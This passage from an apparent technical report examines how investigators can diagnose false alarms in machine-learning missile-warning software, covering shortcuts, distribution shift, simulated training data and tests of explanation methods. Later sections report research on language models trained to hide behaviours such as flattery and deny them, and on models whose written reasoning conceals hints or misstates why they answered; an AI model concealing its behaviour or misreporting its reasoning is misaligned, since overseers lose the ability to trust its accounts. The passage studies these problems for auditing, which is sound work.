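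Deception is the one cause that replay cannot identify, because an input produces the same score whether it arose by chance or someone designed it. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) warned that an adversary can craft an input that reliably makes a trained model give the wrong answer. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) adds that the changes to such an input can be too small for a person to notice. Investigators would need other evidence, such as signs that someone had altered the recordings or the training data, or intelligence about an adversary's plans. They should also check how often similar inputs occur naturally. If similar cloud edges appear a hundred times a season, investigators don't need to assume that someone arranged this one.

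Failing to find an innocent cause is weak evidence of deception. Investigators never fully explained NORAD's 1979 alarm, but that was no reason to blame an enemy.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what the network is meant to recognise. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Decoding the "Black Box" of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) gives the example of a program that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves. Most of the huskies had been photographed indoors and most of the wolves outdoors. The program had learned to recognise the setting, and it failed on new photographs.

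Radar images provide closer evidence. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed picture of the ground as the radar moves. The MSTAR dataset contains ten types of military vehicle, and the newer ATRNet-STAR contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. Shaya trained separate networks on full images, images with the vehicle blanked out, and images with everything but the vehicle blanked out. The figures are percentages of vehicles correctly identified.

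| Image content | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A network could still identify the vehicle in nearly three-quarters of the MSTAR images after it had been removed from the picture. Shaya also tested whether the position of the blank square revealed which vehicle was missing in ATRNet-STAR. A network given only the position was right 5.2 per cent of the time, so position explains very little.

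The background-only figures show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle. Shaya trained the background-only networks separately, so the figures do not prove that a network trained on full images uses that information. The new scenes provide better evidence that it uses the background. In those scenes, networks trained on full images did eight percentage points worse than networks that received only the vehicle, so the background must have misled them.

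In earlier work that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues altered the input to a finished classifier, which is closer to what an investigator would do. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the background, and to 27 per cent when they masked the vehicle. It may have needed both, or the large blank areas may have caused the errors, since images with blanked-out pixels are unlike any in ordinary training data. That is a good reason to replace the cloud in the worked example with a realistic scene instead of a black rectangle.

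*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the MSTAR shortcut to how the data were collected, which linked particular vehicles with particular backgrounds. Missile launch data could easily have the same problem. Most test launches come from a few sites, so a network might learn to recognise the coastline near a test range.

Using the background is sometimes justified. A distant infrared target may cover only a few pixels, and *CCDNet* (2026) uses background features to help find such targets. An investigator needs to find out whether the link between background and missile would still hold elsewhere. A bright spot over a known missile field is more likely to be a missile than one over a steelworks, but mobile launchers could move to places with no record of launches. According to *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared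 Small Target Detection* (2025), the effect of shortcuts on detecting small moving targets in infrared is largely unexplored.

### Distribution shift

A shortcut often causes no trouble until the inputs change. Distribution shift can also cause errors without a shortcut, because the network has had no relevant examples. Shaya measured this by changing the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. When a network had trained at only one angle, its accuracy at that angle was mostly above 80 per cent. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

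Adding training examples of some vehicle types at the new angle made the networks worse at recognising the types still missing from that angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types was 22.4 per cent when no type had examples at the new angle, but 9.0 per cent when 30 of the 40 types did. In the second case, the networks labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of missing types as one of those 30. They had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from that angle must be one of the 30. If warning software behaved in the same way, it might label an unfamiliar missile as a familiar object, and nothing on the screen would reveal the gap in its training data.

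Investigators need a pattern of errors to diagnose distribution shift, so one false alarm is not enough. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) describes a filter whose developers found such a pattern after putting it into use. The filter removed about 90 per cent of the false tracks but also 0.4 per cent of real objects. When the developers sorted its inputs into eight main types of image, they found that it did poorly on types missing from its training data. Investigators could sort warning data in the same way, by satellite, season, viewing angle and type of cloud.

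Written rules are less sensitive to distribution shift, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested both approaches on infrared datasets that had not been used to train the networks. In one comparison, the four hand-designed methods produced 54 to 625 false alarms per million pixels, while most of the networks produced fewer than 100.

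### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Ordinary test results may not reveal these problems, because two networks can score equally well on a test and behave differently on new data. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, two networks, DNANet and MSHNet, were trained on the same infrared dataset. On a second dataset, DNANet found 91.7 per cent of the targets and MSHNet found 91.9 per cent, and they outlined the targets equally well. On a third, DNANet produced 58 false alarms per million pixels and MSHNet produced 123.

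There was some sign of this difference on the second dataset, where MSHNet already had more false alarms (23 against 15). On the third, it also found slightly more targets (83 per cent against 80). It may simply have had a greater tendency to report targets. But anyone who had compared only the detection rates and outlines on the second dataset would have had no reason to expect twice as many false alarms on the third.

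*Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger difference. Two networks, SCTransNet and UIU-Net, each found about 95 per cent of targets after training on a single dataset. After training on several datasets, SCTransNet still had a false-alarm figure of about 15, while UIU-Net's rose from 62 to 7,009. UIU-Net's detection rate fell by less than three percentage points. A jump in false alarms that large may partly reflect a training run that went wrong. Even so, it shows that training on data from more sensors can make a detector much worse while barely changing its detection rate.

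In the radar experiments, Shaya compared the standard network with SARATR-X, which had first learned from about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR. On images without the vehicles, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the standard network 73.3. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can extract more information from the background.

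Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual tests do not determine which of many possible solutions a network will learn. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues with showing in 2022 that models with equal results on ordinary test data could diverge under more demanding tests. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) cites earlier work in which repeatedly training networks of the same design, changing only the random seed, produced models with identical test results but significantly different behaviour. The seed is the number from which the computer generates random choices such as a network's starting values.

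The differences may be concentrated in particular groups. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, notes that such differences are more evident within subgroups, such as images from one site, than in overall results. A warning network could likewise score well on average but do badly on one satellite's winter data.

This complicates the comparison of model versions. Suppose the previous version gives the cloud edge a score of 0.20. The new training data may have taught the current version to react to clouds, or the two versions may differ only because of their random seeds. To find out, engineers could train ten networks on the new data and ten on the old, each with a different seed, and replay the event through all 20. If nine of the networks trained on the new data raise the alarm and none of the others do, the new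 data very probably caused the reaction. If only one or two in each group raise it, random variation in training is a better explanation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly compares networks that are about equally accurate, measuring how much their predictions differ and whether they rely on the same parts of the input.

### Scarce launches and simulated data

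These tests require examples, and real launches are scarce. The Space Force's figures for its false-track project imply about 5.4 real launches a month, or about 650 in ten years. If these were spread evenly over ten missile types and four seasons, each combination would have about 16 examples. Other official figures suggest more launches, but most would probably be short-range missiles from a few wars. There might be no recording of a particular missile rising past a sunlit cloud edge.

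Developers can fill such gaps with simulated data, but this creates another difficulty. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find drones in infrared images and tested them on 3,000 real images. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding drones, avoiding false detections and locating drones accurately. The largest version of one detector, RF-DETR, scored as follows.

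| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated | 0.463 |
| 100 real | 0.698 |
| 20,000 simulated, then 100 real | 0.713 |

Training on 100 real images worked better than training on 20,000 simulated ones, except with an older detector, Faster R-CNN, which learned almost nothing from the real images (0.012) and did better with the simulated ones (0.287). Liiv and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation only imitated the look of infrared images and did not model heat accurately, so a more accurate simulation might have given better results.

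The simulated drones were smooth, evenly lit shapes, whereas real drones had hot and cool patches. The simulated backgrounds had more detail than a real infrared camera usually records. Real cameras also adjust their contrast automatically, each in its own way, so the same target can look different from one camera to the next.

Differences between training data and real scenes make it hard to separate the candidate causes of an unexpected reaction. Suppose developers train a warning network on simulated plumes and real harmless scenes, and the simulated plumes are all unusually smooth. The network may learn to classify smooth bright objects as missiles, and later give a high score to a smooth patch of sunlit cloud. An investigator could call this a shortcut, because the network used smoothness instead of the shape or motion of a plume. It is also distribution shift, because the data in use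 differ from the simulation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the gap between simulated and real images as one kind of distribution shift. If the camera's contrast processing had smoothed the cloud, preprocessing would also be a cause, and all three descriptions would be correct.

The direct way to check would be to retrain on real plumes instead of simulated ones, but the developers used simulation because they had too few real plumes. The same problem arises with methane leaks, which satellites also detect as plumes. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a network trained on 3.6 million simulated plumes, with too few labelled real ones to check fully how realistic the simulation was. The paper argues that the simulation must have been realistic enough because the network worked on real satellite data.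 Engineers could make that argument about test launches, but not about a large nuclear attack, because there are no real data from one.

It is not clear how far this affects the American false-track software. C4ISRNET described the software's training data as real-world, which would avoid most of the problem. But the developers also have to train it on new foreign weapons, and may have to simulate any they have never recorded in flight.

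### More than one cause

Changing one element at a time can also mislead investigators when several causes are present. Han and colleagues' method assumes only one fault at a time, but real events can involve more. The failing chip was only one of three problems that Harold Brown blamed for NORAD's false alerts in 1980. An investigator who tested only the chip would have found a real cause and might have stopped before finding the other two.

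The opposite problem arises when either of two causes is enough to produce the reaction. Suppose that in the cloud-edge example an outdated calibration file had also made the object look far too bright, and that this alone would have raised the alarm. The alarm would then stop only if both the background and the calibration were changed. Changing just one would leave the alarm on, so that element would seem not to be a cause.

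*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a method for investigating accidents in groups of robots and AI agents, uses a measure of responsibility that covers both situations. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that have to change before changing that cause affects the outcome. In the cloud-edge variation, *k* is 1 for both the background and the calibration, so each has a degree of one half. If correcting any one of the three problems in 1980 would have prevented the alerts, *k* is 0 for each problem and each has a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused an AI agent to fail, instead uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among interacting causes. Each cause's share is its average effect over every order in which the changes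 could be made.

If the replay works, investigators can easily test combinations of elements. Seven elements, each in its original or changed form, give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which would take about 21 hours on one computer at ten minutes each. The number grows quickly if investigators try several replacement backgrounds or calibration files, and no list of replacements can include every possible cloud. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of AI agents, therefore treats a search that finds nothing as "no cause found" within the search's stated limits, and never as proof that the tested elements played no part.

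## Explaining the network's output and checking the explanation

In the cloud-edge example, swapping the background showed that something in it had raised the alarm, but not which pixels or what pattern. Post-hoc explanation methods can narrow the search by explaining a model's output after the fact, for example with a map of the pixels that mattered most. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where scientists work on detecting nuclear explosions, values these tools for checking that a network relies on the signal and ignores the background. But a convincing explanation can be wrong, so it needs testing too.

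| Method | What it shows | Cost for one event |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The effect of a tiny change in each pixel | One run forwards and one backwards through the network |
| Integrated gradients | Each pixel's share of the difference from a reference image | About 20 gradient calculations |
| Shapley values | Each feature's average effect when added to the others | Often tens of thousands of runs |
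| Counterfactual example | A small change that reverses the output | A search over many runs, plus software that generates realistic scenes |
| Internal features | Which learned patterns the network detected | Little per event, after collecting examples or training a second network |

### Gradients

The simplest method measures how much the score *s* would change if one pixel *x*ⱼ became slightly brighter. This is the gradient ∂*s*/∂*x*ⱼ. Software can calculate it for every pixel at once by working backwards through the layers, and investigators usually view the result as a heatmap over the image.

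The map can be nearly blank when the network is most confident. If the network uses the logistic function to convert a weighted sum *z* into a score *s* between 0 and 1, the gradient of the score is multiplied by that function's slope, *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at 0.9999. Engineers can avoid this by taking the gradient of *z* instead. Even then, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a whole cloud bank.

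Integrated gradients deal with larger changes. The software starts from a reference image *x*′, turns it gradually into the event image *x*, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*s*/∂*x*ⱼ at the point *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the reference to the event. The pixels' credits add up to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice a sum replaces the integral. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 20 steps.

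The heatmap depends on the reference image. If the reference is completely black, any pixel that is also black in the event has *x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ = 0 and gets no credit, even if the network relied on the dark sky beside the cloud. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a training example and a blurred image. It argues that all such methods rely on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should also report the reference image.

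### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, can divide a score among the features of a track, such as speed and brightness, just as they divide an outcome among several causes. The credit for feature *i* is its average effect on the score over every order of adding the features:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *d* is the number of features and the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when the software keeps the event's values for the features in *S* and takes the rest from a set of reference tracks. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

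Suppose a network scores a track at 0.95, and the reference tracks average 0.05. If only the speed comes from the event, the score is 0.15, and if only the brightness does, it is 0.35. With two features there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

- Speed: ½ × (0.15 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.35
- Brightness: ½ × (0.35 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.55

The credits add up to 0.90, the difference between 0.95 and 0.05. Brightness appears to be the main reason for the alarm. Suppose these reference tracks were satellites, which are fast but dim, and an analyst replaces them with fires, which are bright but hardly move.

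| | Compared with satellites | Compared with fires |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature from the event | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score with speed only | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Score with brightness only | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Credit for speed** | **0.35** | **0.65** |
| **Credit for brightness** | **0.55** | **0.25** |

The main reason for the same network's output can change with what the track is compared with. It is brightness when the track is compared with satellites and speed when it is compared with fires. Both calculations are correct, because those are the main ways the track differs from each group. "The network reacted to brightness" is therefore an incomplete finding unless the investigator names the comparison. A contractor who wanted to blame somebody else's calibration could choose satellites as the comparison to make brightness the main reason.

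Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of features. Fifty features have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about a thousand trillion, so software such as the widely used SHAP package estimates the values from a sample. For tables of measurements, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 subsets with 100 reference samples each, or 50,000 runs, which would take 50 seconds at a millisecond per run. For images, analysts can reduce the number of subsets by treating whole regions as features. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* did this with radar images, using the Shapley value of the clutter around a vehicle to measure how much a network had come to depend on it.

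Mixing features from different tracks can also create a track that no real object could produce, such as one with a missile's speed and a lorry's altitude, and the network's score for it may mean little. One can instead average only over reference tracks that resemble the event in the features the software keeps, but this can give credit to a feature the network never uses if it usually accompanies one the network does use. The choice may not always matter much. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scored explanations by the predictions one can derive from them, and the two versions did almost equally well on two families of tree-based models (0.814 against 0.813, and 0.857 against 0.859). This is mildly reassuring for false-track software that sorts measured features with decision trees.

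### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a slightly altered input that reverses the output. For the cloud-edge alarm, a search might find that blurring the edge across a dozen pixels lowers the score below the threshold. An engineer can confirm this by running the network once on the blurred image, so a counterfactual is easier to check than a heatmap.

If the software may change any pixel, however, it will often find a faint noise pattern that reverses the output but has nothing to do with clouds. Developers therefore restrict the search to images that a generative model rates as realistic. The result then depends on what that model has learned to draw, and a model trained on few high clouds may never produce the change that matters. There can also be several good answers. Blurring the edge would stop the alarm, but moving the object away from the edge might stop it too.

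There is some indirect evidence that counterfactual examples identify the right features. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of removing shortcuts from image classifiers when data are scarce. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those without, and the most consistent method added counterfactual examples to the training data. That method would probably have failed if the examples had usually changed the wrong features.

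### Looking inside the network

Other methods examine activations, the numbers that the network's middle layers compute to produce a score. To test whether the network responds to cloud edges, engineers can record the activations for frames with and without them, then find the direction *v*, called a concept activation vector, that best separates the two groups. The slope of the score along this direction, ∇ₐ*s* · *v*, shows whether the score rises as the activations *a* become more like those for a cloud edge. The calculation takes little compute, but engineers must first think of cloud edges as a possible influence.

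A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Analysts do not have to specify a concept in advance. They name each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the naming is partly guesswork.

Recent tests of such features come mostly from language models, and the results are modest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features one at a time and measured the effect on the output. The importance scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of that effect, and they did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

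In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as excessive flattery, and not to admit it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool, which produced many varied prompts and collected the responses, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little.

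Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result with behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour. However, in the only tool they checked for causal claims, the output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

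An infrared classifier is much smaller than a language model and may be easier to study, but the same gap could arise. An active "cloud edge" feature would show that the network had detected the edge, but the score might still depend on something else. Engineers can check this on a test bench by setting the feature to zero, running the remaining layers and seeing whether the score falls. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions because they were testing what the agent could learn by reading alone.

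### Randomised weights and planted shortcuts

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and drew the heatmap again. A random network has learned nothing about the images, so its heatmap should look different. If it does not, the heatmap probably reflects outlines in the picture rather than what the network learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test.

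*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation's failure on this test depended on the task and the data. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the right answer, the method highlighted that object, and its map for a random network looked different. Investigators should therefore run the test on infrared frames from the warning system itself. Passing would rule out one serious fault, but the map could still be wrong.

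A harder test is to plant a shortcut, so that the researchers know what the explanation should reveal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed the network's answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

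Heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained them, but they were less effective for the blur. When the researchers looked only at ordinary images, as an engineer unaware of the shortcut would, the methods could not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from normal ones. Some heatmaps also highlighted a shortcut in networks that did not use it. In a study with 200 people, no explanation helped participants detect a shortcut they had not been told about. When they did know about it, only concept activation helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

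The investigators of the cloud-edge alarm are better placed than most of those participants, because the background swap has already led them to suspect the cloud edge and they have an image that contains it. But a bright patch there on the heatmap would not prove that the network used the edge.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts. The two results can both be true, because a statistical comparison may find differences between heatmaps that a person would miss. One way to use this information is to group the heatmaps from thousands of inputs and look for unusual groups. Delzer and Bender describe how researchers used such methods to discover that a network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. In their own tests, however, automatic grouping worked poorly when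 features were complex or groups had very few examples, and both would be true of warning data.

Some newer methods can find causes that heatmaps miss. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using images in which a red patch signalled sheep. The network classified a sheep without a patch as a cow. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep but could not show the cause, because the patch was missing from the picture. Tracing the decision to the most influential training images, and to the parts of them that mattered, revealed the patch. Investigators need access to the training data to do this.

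*Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in pictures of faces and everyday scenes at eleven strengths, from 0 to 100 per cent. As the network came to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images fell, so a good explanation should have given less credit to the real content. The credit given by the *Hide and Seek* method closely followed the accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. On the faces, the credit given by a rival method tended to rise as accuracy fell (−0.84). This is good evidence that an explanation can reflect how strongly a network uses a shortcut, at least for fairly recognisable content such as parts of a face. Nobody has published a comparable test on missile plumes.

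### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5. Retraining can also change an explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients gave unstable results when researchers retrained the same design with a new random seed. If engineers have overwritten the version that raised an alarm, explaining a retrained copy is therefore a poor substitute for explaining the original.

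Agreement between explanations can also be misleading. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to sets of about equally accurate models. LIME fits a simple linear model to a model's outputs around an input. On wine data, it named the same top feature for almost every input in all 27 models. The paper treats this as a lack of variety in LIME's explanations, not as confirmation that they were right. Both methods usually found the right top features, but about 14 per cent of the applicable pairs of models failed a check on how their outputs changed when those features changed.

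Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures can disagree about which of two explanations is better. One of them, sufficiency, measures how far the network's score for an event falls when the software keeps only the features that the explanation names, so a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when the software removes those features, so a large fall is good.

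| Cause named | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud edge | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Object's movement | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The cloud edge is better on sufficiency, because the score falls by 0.45 when only the cloud edge is kept, compared with 0.55 when only the movement is kept. The movement is better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.35, compared with 0.15 for the cloud edge. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should decide which measure to use. An investigator should use comprehensiveness to find out what would have prevented the alarm, but give more weight to sufficiency when trying to find out what could set off the next one.

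### What credits cannot prove

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that part of the problem is mathematical. Imagine a network with one input, brightness. Its score rises from 0.05 at the reference to a peak of 0.99, then falls slightly to 0.95 at the brightness of the event. Completeness requires brightness to receive a credit of 0.90. The score is falling at that point, so a slightly brighter object would have scored lower, but an investigator who sees the large positive credit might conclude that it would have scored higher.

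Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that when a network's output is just a sum of separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For any credit and any behaviour of the network near the event, a sufficiently flexible network exists that has both. Suppose that someone uses the credits to decide which of two behaviours a network has. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the chance of recognising the other, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

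specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations of a particular trained network may be much more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tables of measurements, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests altered single pixels slightly, so they are weak evidence about whether a map can pick out a whole cloud bank, but they give strong reason not to infer the direction of an effect from a list of credits.

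They recommend instead running the network many times and observing what it does. Suppose that the output never changes faster than the input, and an investigator wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in a feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, *n* random trials find such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials find it 92 per cent of the time. For ten features changing together, they estimate that a 90 per cent chance requires about 20,000 runs, which take 20 seconds at a millisecond each. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and a network that reacts more sharply needs more of them. The method still takes little computing time when the investigator suspects a few specific features.

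### Predicting a new output

The most useful check is to predict from the explanation what the network will do with a new input, then run the network on that input. Karvonen and colleagues give an example from a language model, Gemma-3-27B, which incorrectly described a short piece of computer code. Its answer was that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, changing the names to "a" and "b" should prevent it without changing the arithmetic. The model made the error in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in one of 30 with the new ones.

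An AI agent proposed and tested that explanation by itself. A typical investigation used 5 to 15 such experiments and cost one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, and treat only the measured outcomes as established.

The explanation should also improve on what an observer could have predicted without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with the normalised simulatability gain:

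gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose analysts see the cloud-edge event and its score, then predict whether the network will raise an alarm on 100 other scenes. They are right 70 times without the explanation and 82 times with it. The gain is 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4, so the explanation reduced their errors by 40 per cent. A gain of zero would mean the explanation had not improved their predictions on these scenes, and a negative gain would mean it had made them worse.

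Mayne and colleagues warn against testing an explanation by altering only one thing at a time, which misses interactions, and against artificial changes that produce unrealistic inputs. They used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. For a warning system, analysts can draw test scenes from the archive of raw frames, using other cloud edges from the same season and satellite. They should include some scenes that should cause no alarm if the explanation is right, such as a cloud of the same brightness without a sharp edge. They should also write down their predictions before anyone runs the network, because it is easy to stretch a vague explanation to fit the results.

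| Check to demand | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|
| Draw the map again with random parameters | The map hardly changes |
| Repeat the calculation with other reasonable references | A different feature comes first |
| Explain a copy trained to use cloud edges | The map misses the edge |
| Explain a copy that ignores cloud edges | The map highlights the edge anyway |
| Predict the output for new scenes | The predictions are no better than without the explanation |

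If the predictions succeed, the investigator has learned how the network behaves on scenes like these. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be disastrous.

### Reasons that a system writes for itself

The Defense Innovation Unit has requested a threat-fusion system with transparent reasoning, and a language model could provide that reasoning in fluent prose. It might write that it rates a launch as probable because two satellites detected a rising plume over a known missile field. An investigator could too readily accept that sentence as a record of what caused the rating.

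The language model's written explanation may not describe the right component. If a separate network scored the track and the language model received only the score and some track data, the language model has no access to the scoring network's calculation and can only write a plausible reason for the score. If the language model made the judgement itself, its explanation is closer to the actual process but still incomplete, because its internal activations contain far more than it writes down. Training that rewards the right answer also does not require the written steps to be the ones that led to it.

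*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which language models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and a 2026 finding that a model can keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

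Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models were much more reliable than any of the non-reasoning models tested at describing the cues that had influenced them. The cues were artificial, so the advantage may not extend to every kind of influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A summary of a warning might not meet that condition, because a capable model could reach its judgement before writing the summary.

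Mayne and colleagues applied their prediction test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and income. Other models made 11 to 37 per cent fewer errors in predicting a model's answers when they were given its explanations of its own answers. The gains were only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower when the explanations came from a different model that had given the same answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible explanation, and only a little from the model's knowledge of itself.

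Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which nothing in the first explanation would have led a reader to expect.

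Investigators can test a written reason the way they test a heatmap. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. If a warning system still rates a launch as probable after investigators replace "two satellites" with "one satellite" in its reasoning, the number of satellites in the text probably did not affect the rating.

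An investigator can also ask the model which small change to the input would reverse its answer, then make that change to see whether the answer reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the pass rate on this test rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend among the commercial models they tested, so investigators can't count on a larger model to pass more often.

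A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, uses the model's activations instead of its written output. It trains a second model to describe the activations in plain English and a third to reconstruct them from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate reconstruction, which a false description can also make possible. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions include false claims about the model's input, at a rate that does not fall with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and made the method better at detecting when a hint had misled a model, although prolonged training worsened results on some of their tests.

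For now, such a description is a hypothesis to test, like the model's own account. A warning system that uses a language model to write summaries must therefore also store all of the model's input, including any intelligence reports, so that investigators can change one input and see whether the conclusion changes.

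## Explaining a missed detection

When the software misses a missile, investigators don't have the time, track and score that an alarm would give them to start from. They learn of the miss only if another source reports the launch, and they may never learn of a test missile that falls into an empty stretch of ocean.

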